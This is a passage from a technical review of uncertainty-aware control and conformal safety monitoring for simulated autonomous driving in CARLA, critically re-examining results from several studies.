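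There is a standard argument for why such a guarantee is possible at all. Let $V_b(s)$ be the value of following the rule-based planner from situation $s$ onwards, and $Q_b(s,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ once and then going back to the planner. If the combined policy $\pi$ only ever chooses actions for which $Q_b(s,\pi(s)) \ge V_b(s)$, then

$$V_b(s) \le Q_b(s, \pi(s)) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V_b(s')] \le \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma Q_b(s', \pi(s'))] \le \dots \le V_\pi(s).$$

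Departing from the planner once doesn't worsen performance, and neither does departing again at the next step, so a policy that departs in this way at every step performs at least as well as the planner.

The argument assumes the true values are known, but the car has only estimates. If each accepted departure from the planner's action is actually 0.005 worse, on a scale where a successful drive is worth 1, the total loss over a turn with 50 decisions can reach about 0.22 at a discount factor of 0.995. Whether the guarantee holds in practice depends on how well the method detects errors in its estimates.

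### Ten networks vote on a left turn

Zhou and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the 2023 continuous-improvement study, tested a related method called uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL) in CARLA. UBRL uses a deep ensemble of ten value networks, each trained on its own random selection of the agent's experience.

Their training target replaces the highest next value with the value of the planner's next action:

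$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi_b(s'))$$

Zhou and colleagues say they made this choice for stability. It also means that the networks estimate $Q_b$, the quantity in the argument above, and it prevents a chance overestimate from spreading through the maximum.

The rule-based planner generates seven possible trajectories, predicts where other cars will be (for example by assuming they carry on in a straight line), and picks the cheapest trajectory without a collision. It brakes if there is none. The agent chooses among the same seven trajectories and a braking one. At each decision, UBRL works as follows:

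1. Each network compares every action with the planner's choice, and the action that the most networks rate higher becomes the candidate.
2. The candidate's average value over the ten networks must be at least as high as that of the planner's choice.
3. The share of networks that favour the candidate must exceed a threshold.
4. Both actions must have come up often enough in training in similar situations.

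If any check fails, the planner's action goes ahead.

The second and third checks catch different errors. If nine of ten networks rate the candidate 0.01 higher and the other rates it 0.5 lower, the candidate gets 90% of the votes but has a lower average. If three networks rate it 0.5 higher and seven rate it 0.01 lower, it has a higher average but gets only 30% of the votes.

The fourth check addresses a weakness in the voting, which again picks the option that looks best among several uncertain ones. If each vote in an untrained ensemble were a coin toss, a given action would get at least seven of the ten votes 17% of the time. With seven alternatives to the planner's choice and independent votes, at least one alternative would get that many 73% of the time.

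Measured disagreement is also a weak sign of missing data in the three cases that Zhou and colleagues describe in detail:

| Times the case came up in training | Variance of the ten values |
|---|---|
| 431 | 0.005 |
| 38 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.017 |

The variance rises as the amount of training falls, as it should. But the variance with no training is only 1.3 times as large as with 38 updates, a difference that a threshold could easily miss, while the count clearly separates the two cases.

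Counting traffic situations is difficult because no two are identical. Zhou and colleagues divide the range of each quantity that describes a situation into ten intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, and situations in the same cell count as the same. Two cars, each with a two-dimensional position, a speed and a heading, give $10^8$ cells, but the agent trained on only about 300,000 frames. Counting is feasible at one junction because traffic there uses only a small fraction of the cells, but it would be much harder for a whole town.

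### What the left-turn test measured

In the test, the car had to turn left across traffic at a T-junction without traffic lights, and the other cars' behaviour varied randomly. Zhou and colleagues saved the networks at many stages of training and gave each version 1,000 attempts. The plain reinforcement learning agent, which didn't have the planner as a safeguard, did worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps and levelled off after about 200,000. UBRL did better than the planner at every stage. Its starting success rate of 67.2% is probably close to the planner's own, since untrained networks rarely pass the checks. With 1,000 attempts, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points at the start and 0.7 at the end, so the improvement at this junction is not due to chance.

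In one published drive, the learned policy was crossing a junction with a variance of 0.007. A fifth of a second later, its proposed action was to keep going in a situation that had never come up in training, and the variance rose to 0.028. UBRL switched to the planner, which braked almost to a standstill while a car crossed in front. After another 0.4 seconds, the learned policy took over again and completed the turn.

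The success rate doesn't show how much safer the driving became, because it counts both crashes and five-second stops as failures, and Zhou and colleagues don't report the two separately. A car that waits six seconds for a safe gap therefore fails. The planner may have failed many of its attempts by waiting, in which case the learned policy improved on it mainly by hesitating less.

The reward makes this more plausible. It is 1 for completing the turn and 0 for either kind of failure, with a discount factor of 0.995 per step. At ten decisions per second, a certain success after ten seconds is worth 0.61, and an 80% chance of success after five seconds is worth 0.62. An action can therefore "beat" the planner by being faster and more dangerous. (The training total of 300,000 frames in about 30,000 attempts works out at only ten frames per attempt. If the agent really made so few decisions,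 discounting hardly matters.)

Zhou and colleagues also varied the vote threshold after 300,000 steps of training. Above 0.4, success fell as the threshold rose, because the car used the learned policy less, and at a threshold of 1 it never used that policy. The learned policy was good by that stage, so this test mainly shows how too much caution lowers success. The best threshold for a half-trained policy could be quite different. Zhou and colleagues varied the required training count at several stages of training. Requiring some previous training improved the results, but requiring more than about 80 occurrences could lower them.

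Zhou and colleagues trained and tested their agent at the same junction, so the situations it hadn't been trained on came from chance variations in traffic rather than from a new kind of road. They warn that 120,000 frames was enough only for this scenario and that real roads may need far more. If so, a car could depend on its planner for a long time.

### Penalizing uncertainty when the agent can't experiment

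With UBRL, the agent can discover that an action is bad by trying it in the simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from existing recordings, so it cannot test an action it overrates, and the overestimate remains. Huang and colleagues give this as the reason offline methods keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour.

A model-based method trains a network to predict what will happen after each action, then searches for actions with good predicted results. The search tends to find the model's mistakes. If the training recordings contain no car pulling out into a narrow gap, the model may predict that the other drivers will make room.

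The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the model's uncertainty, often measured as disagreement in an ensemble, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Among earlier methods, MOPO works this way, while MOReL treats poorly known situations as terminal states with a large penalty.

*UMBRELLA* (2021), by Diehl and colleagues, applies model-based offline learning to driving. Its model can predict several ways the traffic might develop after the same action, which covers aleatoric uncertainty. The pessimistic variant handles epistemic uncertainty by planning with the ensemble member that predicts the worst outcome, rather than by subtracting a penalty. This is close to the worst-case rule in robust imitative planning, except that UMBRELLA's networks predict consequences instead of scoring how expert-like a plan is.

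The two approaches can choose different plans. In this example, three models predict the total reward of three plans, and for simplicity the penalty applies to the total, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the standard deviation as $u$:

| Plan | Predicted rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus penalty | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a long gap | 7, 7, 6 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 6 |
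| Take a medium gap | 9, 9, 5 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Force a way in | 12, 10, 2 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 2 |

Without the penalty or the worst-case rule, the car forces its way in. The penalty makes it take the medium gap, and the worst-case rule makes it wait. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 would make the car wait under the penalty too. The worst-case rule has no such setting, but it gets more cautious as the ensemble grows, because a larger ensemble is more likely to include a very pessimistic prediction.

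Both rules depend on why the models disagree. If each prediction is one random sample of what the other drivers might do, the disagreement is partly aleatoric, and the agent is penalized at every busy junction. Averaging several samples from each model before comparing the models would remove much of this effect.

Diehl and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for *UMBRELLA* in challenging driving simulations and on a public dataset of real driving.

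### Telling the agent that its perception is faulty

In all these methods, the designer decides how uncertainty changes the action. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent the uncertainty as an input and lets it learn what to do.

The task was deliberately simple. In CARLA's Town 2, the car had to drive 150 metres straight ahead as fast as possible behind two cars that braked occasionally. The agent controlled only the throttle and the brake. It received a coarse overhead image of the road, made up of 4 × 25 grey values, and measurements such as the car's speed.

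Grabowsky and colleagues then edited this image to remove the nearest car in front, both cars in front, the car behind, or all of them, while the real cars stayed on the road. In the mixed condition, the image was either correct or had one of these four faults, chosen at random and kept for 50 to 400 simulator steps before the next choice. The informed agent also received four numbers that showed which fault was active. These numbers identified perception faults perfectly, whereas an ensemble gives a rough estimate of gaps in the training data.

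They trained one agent on correct images, one on the mixed condition without the signal and one on the mixed condition with it, for two million steps each. Every test had 60 runs:

| Agent | Test | Runs finished | Distance | Steps per run | Time braking | Gap to car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct images | Correct | 51 | 141 m | 3,227 | 57% | 23.0 m |
| Trained on correct images | Mixed | 0 | 53 m | 552 | 22% | 22.7 m |
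| Mixed, uninformed | Correct | 42 | 137 m | 3,343 | 62% | 29.2 m |
| Mixed, uninformed | Mixed | 35 | 133 m | 3,818 | 70% | 38.4 m |
| Mixed, informed | Correct | 36 | 125 m | 2,546 | 57% | 24.4 m |
| Mixed, informed | Mixed | 20 | 116 m | 2,516 | 57% | 29.4 m |

The agent trained on correct images treated every image as correct and failed every run in the mixed condition. Training with faults made the uninformed agent drive cautiously everywhere. Even with a correct image, it stayed 29 metres behind the car ahead because it could not tell whether the image was correct.

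The informed agent drove faster than the uninformed agent and kept a smaller gap. In the mixed condition, its speed was about a third higher, calculated as average distance divided by average time. The paper's tables imply 12% in one place and 41% in another. The informed agent also adapted its caution to the fault. When the nearest car in front was missing from the image, its average gap was 6 metres longer than with a correct image, while the uninformed agent's was 2.6 metres longer.

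The informed agent's completion rate was 25 percentage points lower in the mixed condition (95% interval about 8 to 42 points) and was also lower in every other test. Its runs were shorter partly because more of them ended early. The completion figures therefore don't support Grabowsky and colleagues' conclusion that the informed agent generally completes its task faster while taking account of risk.

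The published results don't include a separate collision count, but the informed agent almost certainly collided more often than the uninformed one. A run failed if the agent collided, reached 7,500 steps, or covered less than 3 metres in the first 500 steps. If the published spreads are standard deviations over the 60 mixed runs, at most six of the informed agent's runs can have reached the step limit, and at most three can have failed to cover the first 3 metres in time. At least 31 of its 40 failures would then be collisions, while the uninformed agent had only 25 failures of any kind.

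### Why would more information lead to more crashes?

The informed agent earned about 16% less reward in the mixed condition. With perfect training, the signal could not have lowered its reward, because an agent can ignore an input. The most likely explanation is that training didn't find the best way to use the signal. Grabowsky and colleagues trained each type of agent only once, so chance differences between training runs may also explain much of the gap.

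The signal may also have given the agent less new information than it seems. Two cars always started ahead of the agent, so an empty road in the image already indicated a fault. The uninformed agent had learned to respond cautiously to an empty image without any signal. When all the other cars were missing from the image, it braked 95% of the time and covered only 46 metres on average before the run ended, usually at or near the time limit.

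Neither agent had a good reason to stop when it couldn't see, because of how the reward was set. An agent lost 50 points for either a collision or reaching the time limit, and gained between 3 and 5 for every metre of progress. Driving 100 metres and then hitting a car therefore earned at least 250 points, while waiting safely until time ran out earned −50. With both front cars missing for the whole run, the informed agent finished one run in 60. Its runs ended after an average of 96 metres and 1,532 steps, far below the time limit, so nearly all of the unfinished runs must have ended in a collision.

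### Learned caution or a fixed threshold?

If a fixed uncertainty threshold triggers braking, the car brakes at the same level of uncertainty whether it is moving at 10 or 50 km/h and whether the next car is 8 or 80 metres away. An agent that receives uncertainty as an input can learn to vary its response with speed and distance.

An agent can also learn which kind of uncertainty matters. In one published run, when the image left out only the car behind, the informed agent closed to between 10 and 15 metres from the car in front. When the image left out a car in front, the agent slowly let the gap grow. A single threshold on total uncertainty would have made it brake in both cases. An engineer could set a separate rule for each combination of fault, speed and distance, but would soon have a large number of rules based on guesses.

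An agent that takes uncertainty as an input learns how cautious to be from its reward, so an engineer who finds the car too bold has to change the reward and train again. Changing a threshold is quick and requires no retraining, and Zhou and colleagues could try several vote thresholds on the same trained networks. At the strictest setting, the planner made every decision, so they knew exactly what the car would do. An agent with an uncertainty input has no such setting. Its network determines how it responds to an unusual signal, and that response may be unreliable outside the training data.

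A real uncertainty estimate also makes mistakes, and the perfect signal in Grabowsky's experiment gave the agent no practice with them. In the mixed condition, three of the five equally likely image types leave out at least one car in front. Suppose an estimator reports whether a front car is missing and is wrong 10% of the time. When it reports that the view ahead is complete, the probability of a missing car is

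$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 14\%.$$

An agent trained with the perfect signal has learned that this probability is zero and may close the gap. It would have to train with the estimator's errors to learn how far it can rely on the estimator.

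## Do the stated confidence levels hold in the simulator?

An agent can allow for an estimator's mistakes only if the estimates are calibrated, so that the stated confidence matches how often they are right. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) set a collision monitor in CARLA to flag at least 90% of dangerous trajectories. It flagged 89.6% with one underlying model and 88.4% with another, but it also raised an alarm on about half of the safe frames. The alarms did not affect how the car drove, and the 90% guarantee would no longer apply if they did.

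### Correcting a network's stated uncertainty

Nozarian, Müller and Slusallek (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration of Imitation Learning Policy in Autonomous Driving*, extended an imitation-trained driving policy in three ways, with a predicted variance, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble. They then combined these agents with isotonic regression, which learns a correction from held-out examples. For steering, the correction works as follows:

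1. For each held-out image, take the network's predicted distribution $F$ and calculate $F(y)$, the probability it gives to steering values at or below the expert's actual value $y$.
2. For each level $p$, count the share of images with $F(y) \le p$. If the network is calibrated, the share is 10% at the 10% level, 50% at the 50% level and so on.
3. Fit a function $R$ that turns stated levels into observed shares. It may have any shape as long as it never decreases.
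4. On new images, use $R(F(y))$ in place of $F(y)$.

Suppose the network is overconfident, and the counts look like this:

| Stated level | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 98% | 90% |

The network's 80% interval, from its 10% level to its 90% level, contains only 58% of the expert's actions. The corrected interval runs from the old 2% level to the old 98% level. For a Gaussian, this makes the interval 60% wider, extending it from 1.28 to 2.05 standard deviations on each side.

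Isotonic regression can also correct collision probabilities. Noise in the counts can make the observed collision rate fall as the stated probability rises, and the method merges neighboring groups where this happens. For example, if four equally large groups of drives, ordered from lowest to highest stated probability, have collision rates of 30%, 50%, 40% and 70%, isotonic regression merges the middle two and assigns both 45%.

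Nozarian and colleagues report that the ensemble with isotonic regression gave accurate uncertainty estimates and drove significantly better than the policy they started from. The better driving probably comes from the ensemble rather than the isotonic regression. If a car follows the mean of the predicted actions, correcting the spread around that mean doesn't change where it goes.

The correction holds on average over scenes like the held-out ones. If straight roads and turns are equally common, an interval with 90% coverage overall may contain 99% of the expert's actions on straight roads and 81% on turns. In a new town where the steering errors are twice as large but the network doesn't predict a larger spread, the corrected 80% interval in the example contains only about 48% of the expert's actions.

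### Split conformal prediction

Isotonic regression doesn't say how many held-out examples are enough. Split conformal prediction does, and it guarantees a chosen coverage without assuming that the errors follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds:

1. Train the network on one set of recordings and hold out $n$ others.
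2. Give each held-out case a score that measures how wrong the network was, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, with
$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$
4. For a new pedestrian, draw a circle around the predicted position with the threshold as its radius.

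With 19 held-out cases and a miss rate of 10%, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$. If the 18th smallest error is 0.8 m, the circle has a radius of 0.8 m.

If the new pedestrian is the same kind of case as the 19 held-out ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The pedestrian falls inside the circle if the error takes one of the first 18 places, so the chance is 18/20, or 90%. This is true whatever the quality of the network, although a poor network gets a larger circle.

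Low miss rates require many held-out cases. If $k$ is larger than $n$, no held-out error is large enough to serve as the threshold, and the circle must be infinite. A miss rate of 10% therefore needs at least nine held-out cases, and a miss rate of 0.1% needs at least 999.

The 90% coverage is also an average over all the held-out sets a researcher might have drawn. With 19 held-out cases, about one set in twelve gives a true coverage below 80%, because its errors happened to be small. With 999 cases, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about one percentage point.

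### Average coverage can hide missed dangers

If 50 of 1,000 planned trajectories lead to a collision, a monitor that labels every trajectory safe is right in 95% of cases. It meets a 90% coverage target while missing all 50 collisions.

Label-conditional conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each outcome. The threshold for "unsafe" comes only from held-out trajectories that ended in a collision, so the guarantee holds for unsafe cases considered on their own. The method needs enough recorded collisions to set this threshold.

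Coverage can still vary within each group when the groups have separate thresholds. For example, the monitor could catch every collision with a wall but miss many with pedestrians. Marques and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can use finite data to guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual input.

### Planning around pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) used such circles to steer a car through a CARLA intersection with four pedestrians, who had random starting points, destinations and speeds. The researchers recorded 2,600 sets of pedestrian paths and used 1,000 to train a prediction network, 1,500 to set the thresholds and 100 for testing. Twice a second, the planner predicted the pedestrians' positions up to five seconds ahead and looked for a path for the car that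 kept a safety distance from every circle.

Lindemann and colleagues divided the 5% total chance of failure allowed over a drive by 30 planning steps, which leaves about 0.17% for each. The threshold, which determines the size of the circle, is then the second-largest of the 1,500 held-out errors in the recordings.

The car came closer than the safety distance in one of the 100 test runs. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the result is consistent with the 5% target. Individual predictions missed less often than the thresholds allowed. For the next planning step, the pedestrians were inside their circles 99.985% of the time, compared with a guaranteed 99.83%.

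But the guarantee does not fully cover the planner in the test, for three reasons:

- A 30-second drive has 60 planning steps. With an allowance calculated for 30, the guarantee over the whole drive falls from 95% to 90%.
- The required circle size varied somewhat over the course of a drive, and the researchers used the smallest value for each prediction distance.
- They let the planner violate the distance rule at a cost, because their simple model of the car didn't match CARLA's and the planner could otherwise have been left without any permitted path.

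The good result therefore shows that the method had some margin, but not that the theorem applied. The test also didn't include runs of the planner without the circles, so it doesn't show how many violations the circles prevented.

Caution also made it impossible to plan the whole 30 seconds in advance, because the circles for distant moments left no path to the goal. Replanning every half second solved this, since the circles shrink as each moment gets closer.

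### Checking lane keeping during a drive

A second study, *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023), applied the method to the car's own future motion. It tested two neural network controllers on a long 180-degree left turn in CARLA. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a learned control barrier function, which is meant to keep the car within a safe set of states. Random noise disturbed both controllers, and neither kept the car in its lane every time.

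Each controller drove the turn 1,000 times. The researchers used 700 drives to train a network that predicts the rest of a drive from its beginning, 200 to set the threshold and 100 for testing. They checked two requirements:

- **Safety:** after the first ten seconds, the car stays within 2.25 m of the lane centre.
- **Recovery:** if the car is 1.25 m or more from the centre, then within five seconds it begins a five-second stretch closer than that.

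The score measures how much the prediction overestimated the margin. If the network predicts a largest deviation of 1.65 m, the predicted margin to the 2.25 m limit is 0.60 m. If the car later deviates by 1.95 m, the actual margin is 0.30 m, so the score is 0.30. With 200 held-out drives and a miss rate of 5%, the threshold $C$ is the 191st smallest score. A drive passes the check only if its predicted margin is larger than $C$.

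The share of test drives whose score stayed within the threshold was close to the 95% target:

| Controller | Safety | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 95 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Control barrier function | 95 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

Even the count of 92 is within the expected range, because the standard deviation is about 2.7 with 200 held-out drives and 100 test drives.

The 95% figure covers all drives, not just those that pass the check. At most 5% of all drives can pass and then break the rule, so if only a fifth pass, up to a quarter of those could still break it. Lindemann and colleagues state that they calculate unconditional probabilities, but a passenger whose car has just passed the check would want the probability of breaking the rule given that it passed.

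They also report that in 0 to 2 of every 100 drives, the check cleared the car but the car failed the requirement. Such false reassurance was rare, but that doesn't show the check was useful, because a check that never cleared a drive would make no errors of this kind.

The researchers checked each drive once, at about the same point in the turn. A monitor that repeats the check would have to divide the 5% among the checks, as the pedestrian planner did.

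### A bound on error is not model uncertainty

Both studies limit how often a prediction is wrong by more than a given amount, but neither measures how well the training data support the network's weights. In the pedestrian study, every prediction two seconds ahead gets a circle of the same size, whether the pedestrian is walking along the pavement as usual or doing something that isn't in the recordings. The members of an ensemble, by contrast, could disagree more in the second case.

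Neither study combined the two, but a researcher could do so by dividing each held-out error by the ensemble's disagreement before sorting. The resulting threshold is a multiple of the disagreement, so the circles are larger where the networks disagree more. The average coverage is still guaranteed for cases like the held-out ones, even if the disagreement is a poor guide to the error.

### A vision-language monitor that flags collisions

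If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian planner has no circle to avoid. The 2026 monitor instead uses a vision-language model, which receives a front-camera image with the planned path drawn on it and a fixed prompt to judge whether the path is safe. Marques and colleagues tested two such models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, without further training.

The planner SimLingo supplied the paths while driving in scenarios from Fail2Drive, a benchmark that changes CARLA scenes in controlled ways. The scenarios involved cars that brake hard, pedestrians on the road, and walls. A path counted as unsafe if a simple controller following it for 2.5 seconds hit something. The data comprised 40,455 frames from 90 drives in 30 scenarios. The researchers split the data by scenario, so no test scenario appeared in the calibration data.

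The method builds on the two models' internal activations:

1. On 19,528 frames, it trains a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a collision from the model's internal state just before it answers.
2. It gives each possible label $y$, "safe" or "unsafe", a score $r(x,y)$ equal to one minus the label's estimated probability.
3. It compresses the internal states to points on a two-dimensional map, where frames that the model represents similarly lie close together.
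4. For a new frame $x$, it calculates a local threshold $\hat q_{\text{loc},y}(x)$ for each label. This is the 90% point of the scores of frames with that label, with nearby frames counting more.
5. On 5,606 separate frames, it measures how far the scores exceed their local thresholds and calculates a conformal correction $\hat q_{\text{corr},y}$ for each label.

The output for a frame is the set of labels that pass:

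$$\hat C(x) = \{\, y : r(x,y) \le \hat q_{\text{loc},y}(x) + \hat q_{\text{corr},y} \,\}$$

The set can contain one label, both or neither, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever it contains "unsafe". The separate frames in the last step included 856 unsafe ones, so the correction for "unsafe" is the 772nd smallest of their differences.

The researchers compared the full method with simpler versions on 15,321 test frames, of which 2,489 were unsafe and 12,832 safe:

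| Version | Qwen: unsafe frames flagged | Qwen: false alarms on safe frames | Cosmos: unsafe frames flagged | Cosmos: false alarms on safe frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Model's own probabilities, cautious cut-off | 20.1% | 2.1% | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| No trained classifier | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| One correction for both labels | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
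| Same threshold in every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| No two-dimensional map | 84.3% | 41.6% | 82.4% | 37.9% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

When asked directly, Qwen classified almost every path as safe. The full method flagged nearly all the unsafe ones, but most of its alarms were false. With Qwen, it flagged about 2,230 unsafe frames and 6,647 safe ones, so only about 25% of its alarms were correct. With Cosmos, 28% were correct. Across all test frames, 16% were unsafe, so an alarm from the Qwen monitor raised the probability of a collision by only 9 percentage points. The absence of an alarm was more informative, because only about 4% of the frames without one were unsafe.

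About two thirds of the Qwen alarms came from frames where the set contained both labels. Marques and colleagues suggest that such frames could trigger a different, perhaps milder, response than a clear "unsafe". They don't say how many of the clear alarms were correct, so it's unknown whether this distinction would separate true alarms from false ones.

The full method's advantage over simpler versions is also less certain than its higher detection rate suggests, because most of the simpler versions raised fewer false alarms. The full Qwen monitor flagged about 300 more unsafe frames than the version that uses the same threshold in every scene, but it also flagged about 3,100 more safe ones, or roughly ten extra false alarms for each extra detection. That is still better than chance, because if the simpler version had flagged more frames at random until it matched the full monitor's 89.6%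 detection rate, it would have raised false alarms on 67% of safe frames, compared with 51.8% for the full monitor. But lowering the simpler version's threshold would also have done better than random flagging, and the researchers tested every version at only one target level.

The detection rates of 89.6% and 88.4% both fall within the range that Marques and colleagues expected for a 90% target, roughly 88% to 92%. That range assumes thousands of independent frames, but successive video frames are nearly the same, and the test set probably contains only about 11 of the 30 scenarios, judging by its share of the frames. Swapping in a few different scenarios could have moved the detection rate by much more than two points. The researchers acknowledge the correlation between frames and say that the results are sensitive to the map and weighting settings.

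The monitor has no separate signal for an unfamiliar scene. The weights in the local threshold always add up to one, so a frame unlike any in the calibration data still gets a threshold from the calibration frames closest to it on the map.

All of these results come from scoring frames after SimLingo had driven without the monitor, so no alarm made the car brake or choose another path. The study shows how many dangerous paths the monitor would have flagged, but not how many collisions it would have prevented. If the car had braked at every alarm, it would have braked on half of the safe frames.

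### Why acting on an alarm breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new case are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Without exchangeability, the new error is not equally likely to take each place in the ranking, and the 18/20 argument fails. The sampling bound for Bayesian controllers is similarly limited to the conditions that the trials sampled.

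New scenes are the most obvious problem. If every held-out pedestrian crossed at an intersection, the model's errors on them are a poor guide to its errors on pedestrians in a car park, where most errors may be large.

A car that reacts to its own alarms breaks exchangeability even on familiar roads. Suppose a car encounters 100 dangers, each lasting ten frames, and its monitor flags every frame of 90 of them and none of the other ten. On recordings, the monitor flags 900 of 1,000 unsafe frames, or 90%. If the car brakes at the first alarm and this ends the danger, the 90 detected dangers produce one unsafe frame each, while the ten missed ones still produce ten each. The monitor then flags only 90 of 190 unsafe frames, or 47%. The stated 90% no longer holds, even though the monitor hasn't changed and the drive is much safer.

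Other road users also react to the car. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car. Recordings of this pedestrian are not exchangeable with a scene in which the car accelerates. The problem is circular because the size of the safety circle determines how the car drives, the car's driving changes what pedestrians do, and their behaviour determines how large the circle has to be.

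For the pedestrian planner, Lindemann and colleagues avoided this circularity by assuming that the car doesn't change the pedestrians' behaviour, which they consider approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. Their test used paths recorded in advance, so it could hardly have revealed a violation of this assumption.

### Adjusting the threshold

For shifts that are not too large, Lindemann and colleagues suggest robust conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. For example, if the probability of any event can change by at most five percentage points, calibrating for 95% coverage still guarantees at least 90%. If it can change by more than ten points, even calibrating for 100% can't guarantee 90%. Someone also has to choose the distance without knowing what conditions the car will encounter.

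A second variant gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new conditions, which requires an additional estimate of how the conditions have changed. It can correct for a town with more rain than the recordings if they contain some rain, but it can't correct for roundabouts if the recordings have none.

Adaptive conformal prediction raises the threshold after a miss and lowers it slightly after each success. This works under almost any shift, but it requires prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right, and it guarantees the stated confidence level only as an average over time. A car's predictions could be right for 54 minutes of an hour, wrong for the six minutes it spends at difficult junctions, and still meet a 90% target.

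### Recalibrating while other drivers react

None of these variants directly models how the car's own behaviour changes the data. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect in a simple simulation of their own with two or three vehicles that cross a circle and avoid each other. They compared a threshold set once from 1,000 recorded drives with a threshold that they reset over four rounds of 250 drives, each with the latest version of the planner. In a third version, they also retrained the prediction network in each round:

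| Setting | Method | Predictions outside the safety region | Collisions | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | No safety regions | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two vehicles | One calibration | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles | No safety regions | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
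| Three vehicles | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the target miss rate was 15%. A single calibration was far too cautious, and some vehicles blocked each other and never reached their goals. With three vehicles, all using safety regions, the target was 10%, but a single calibration missed four times as often. A single calibration can therefore be too cautious or not cautious enough, and the calibration data alone don't show which.

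Missing the target didn't lead to many collisions, because even a region of the wrong size keeps vehicles further apart. With three vehicles, 40.4% of the positions lay outside the safety regions, but only 2.3% of the drives ended in a collision, compared with 35.2% without any regions.

Repeated calibration brought the miss rate close to the target, but the comparison is more lenient than it looks. Binny and Dixit set the threshold from the largest error in each drive, so the target limits the share of drives with any miss, while the miss rate in the table is the share of individual predictions that missed. With a miss rate of 7.1% per prediction, more than 10% of the drives could easily have contained at least one miss.

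The repeated calibration also has to converge. If making the planner's safety region 1 m larger changes other drivers' behaviour enough to shift the next calibration by 0.5 m, the differences halve each round and soon become negligible. If the shift is 1.2 m, they grow and the process never settles. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges when the ratio of the second change to the first is below one, but nobody knows this ratio for real traffic. With three vehicles and no retraining, the regions seemed to settle after four rounds but started changing again in later rounds.

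### Keeping the guarantee from one version to the next

During these rounds, the car drives with thresholds that may not be valid yet. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe. They start with a safety radius large enough for any permitted way of driving, collect data with the resulting cautious plan, and then reduce the radius in steps. Before each step, they add a margin for how much the pedestrians might react to the new plan. If $q_j$ is the threshold from the current data and $\pi_j$ the current plan, the next radius has to be at least

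$$q_j + \beta\, \lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert,$$

where the second factor is the largest change in the car's controls and $\beta$ limits how strongly pedestrians respond to it. If 90% of the errors are below 1.2 m, the acceleration changes by up to 0.5 m/s², and each 1 m/s² can move a pedestrian by 0.6 m, the new radius is 1.5 m.

The guarantee depends on how accurate $\beta$ is. Researchers can calculate it in a simulation from the rules that move the pedestrians, but they would have to estimate it for real people, and a pedestrian who suddenly decides to run can exceed any estimate based on gradual reactions. A large $\beta$ is safer but slows progress because it permits only small changes to the plan. The formula also requires at least 231 drives with every new plan for 90% coverage with 99% confidence in the calibration itself.

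Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter, not in CARLA. Their planner fixes all of the car's controls before each drive and changes them only between drives, so the guarantee doesn't cover a car that brakes mid-drive when its monitor raises an alarm.

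## How far can results from CARLA be trusted?

Calibrating an uncertainty estimate in CARLA relies on measurements that vary even when the scene doesn't. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same traffic seed, and the driving score was either 53.7 or 32.2. Small gains from an uncertainty method are therefore hard to establish, though large effects are easier to see. For example, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) altered familiar CARLA scenes, and the average success rate of seven driving programs fell from 63% to 48%. Hardly anyone has tested the same uncertainty estimate both in CARLA and on real roads, so how an estimate from CARLA would perform there is mostly unknown.

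### Why identical runs diverge

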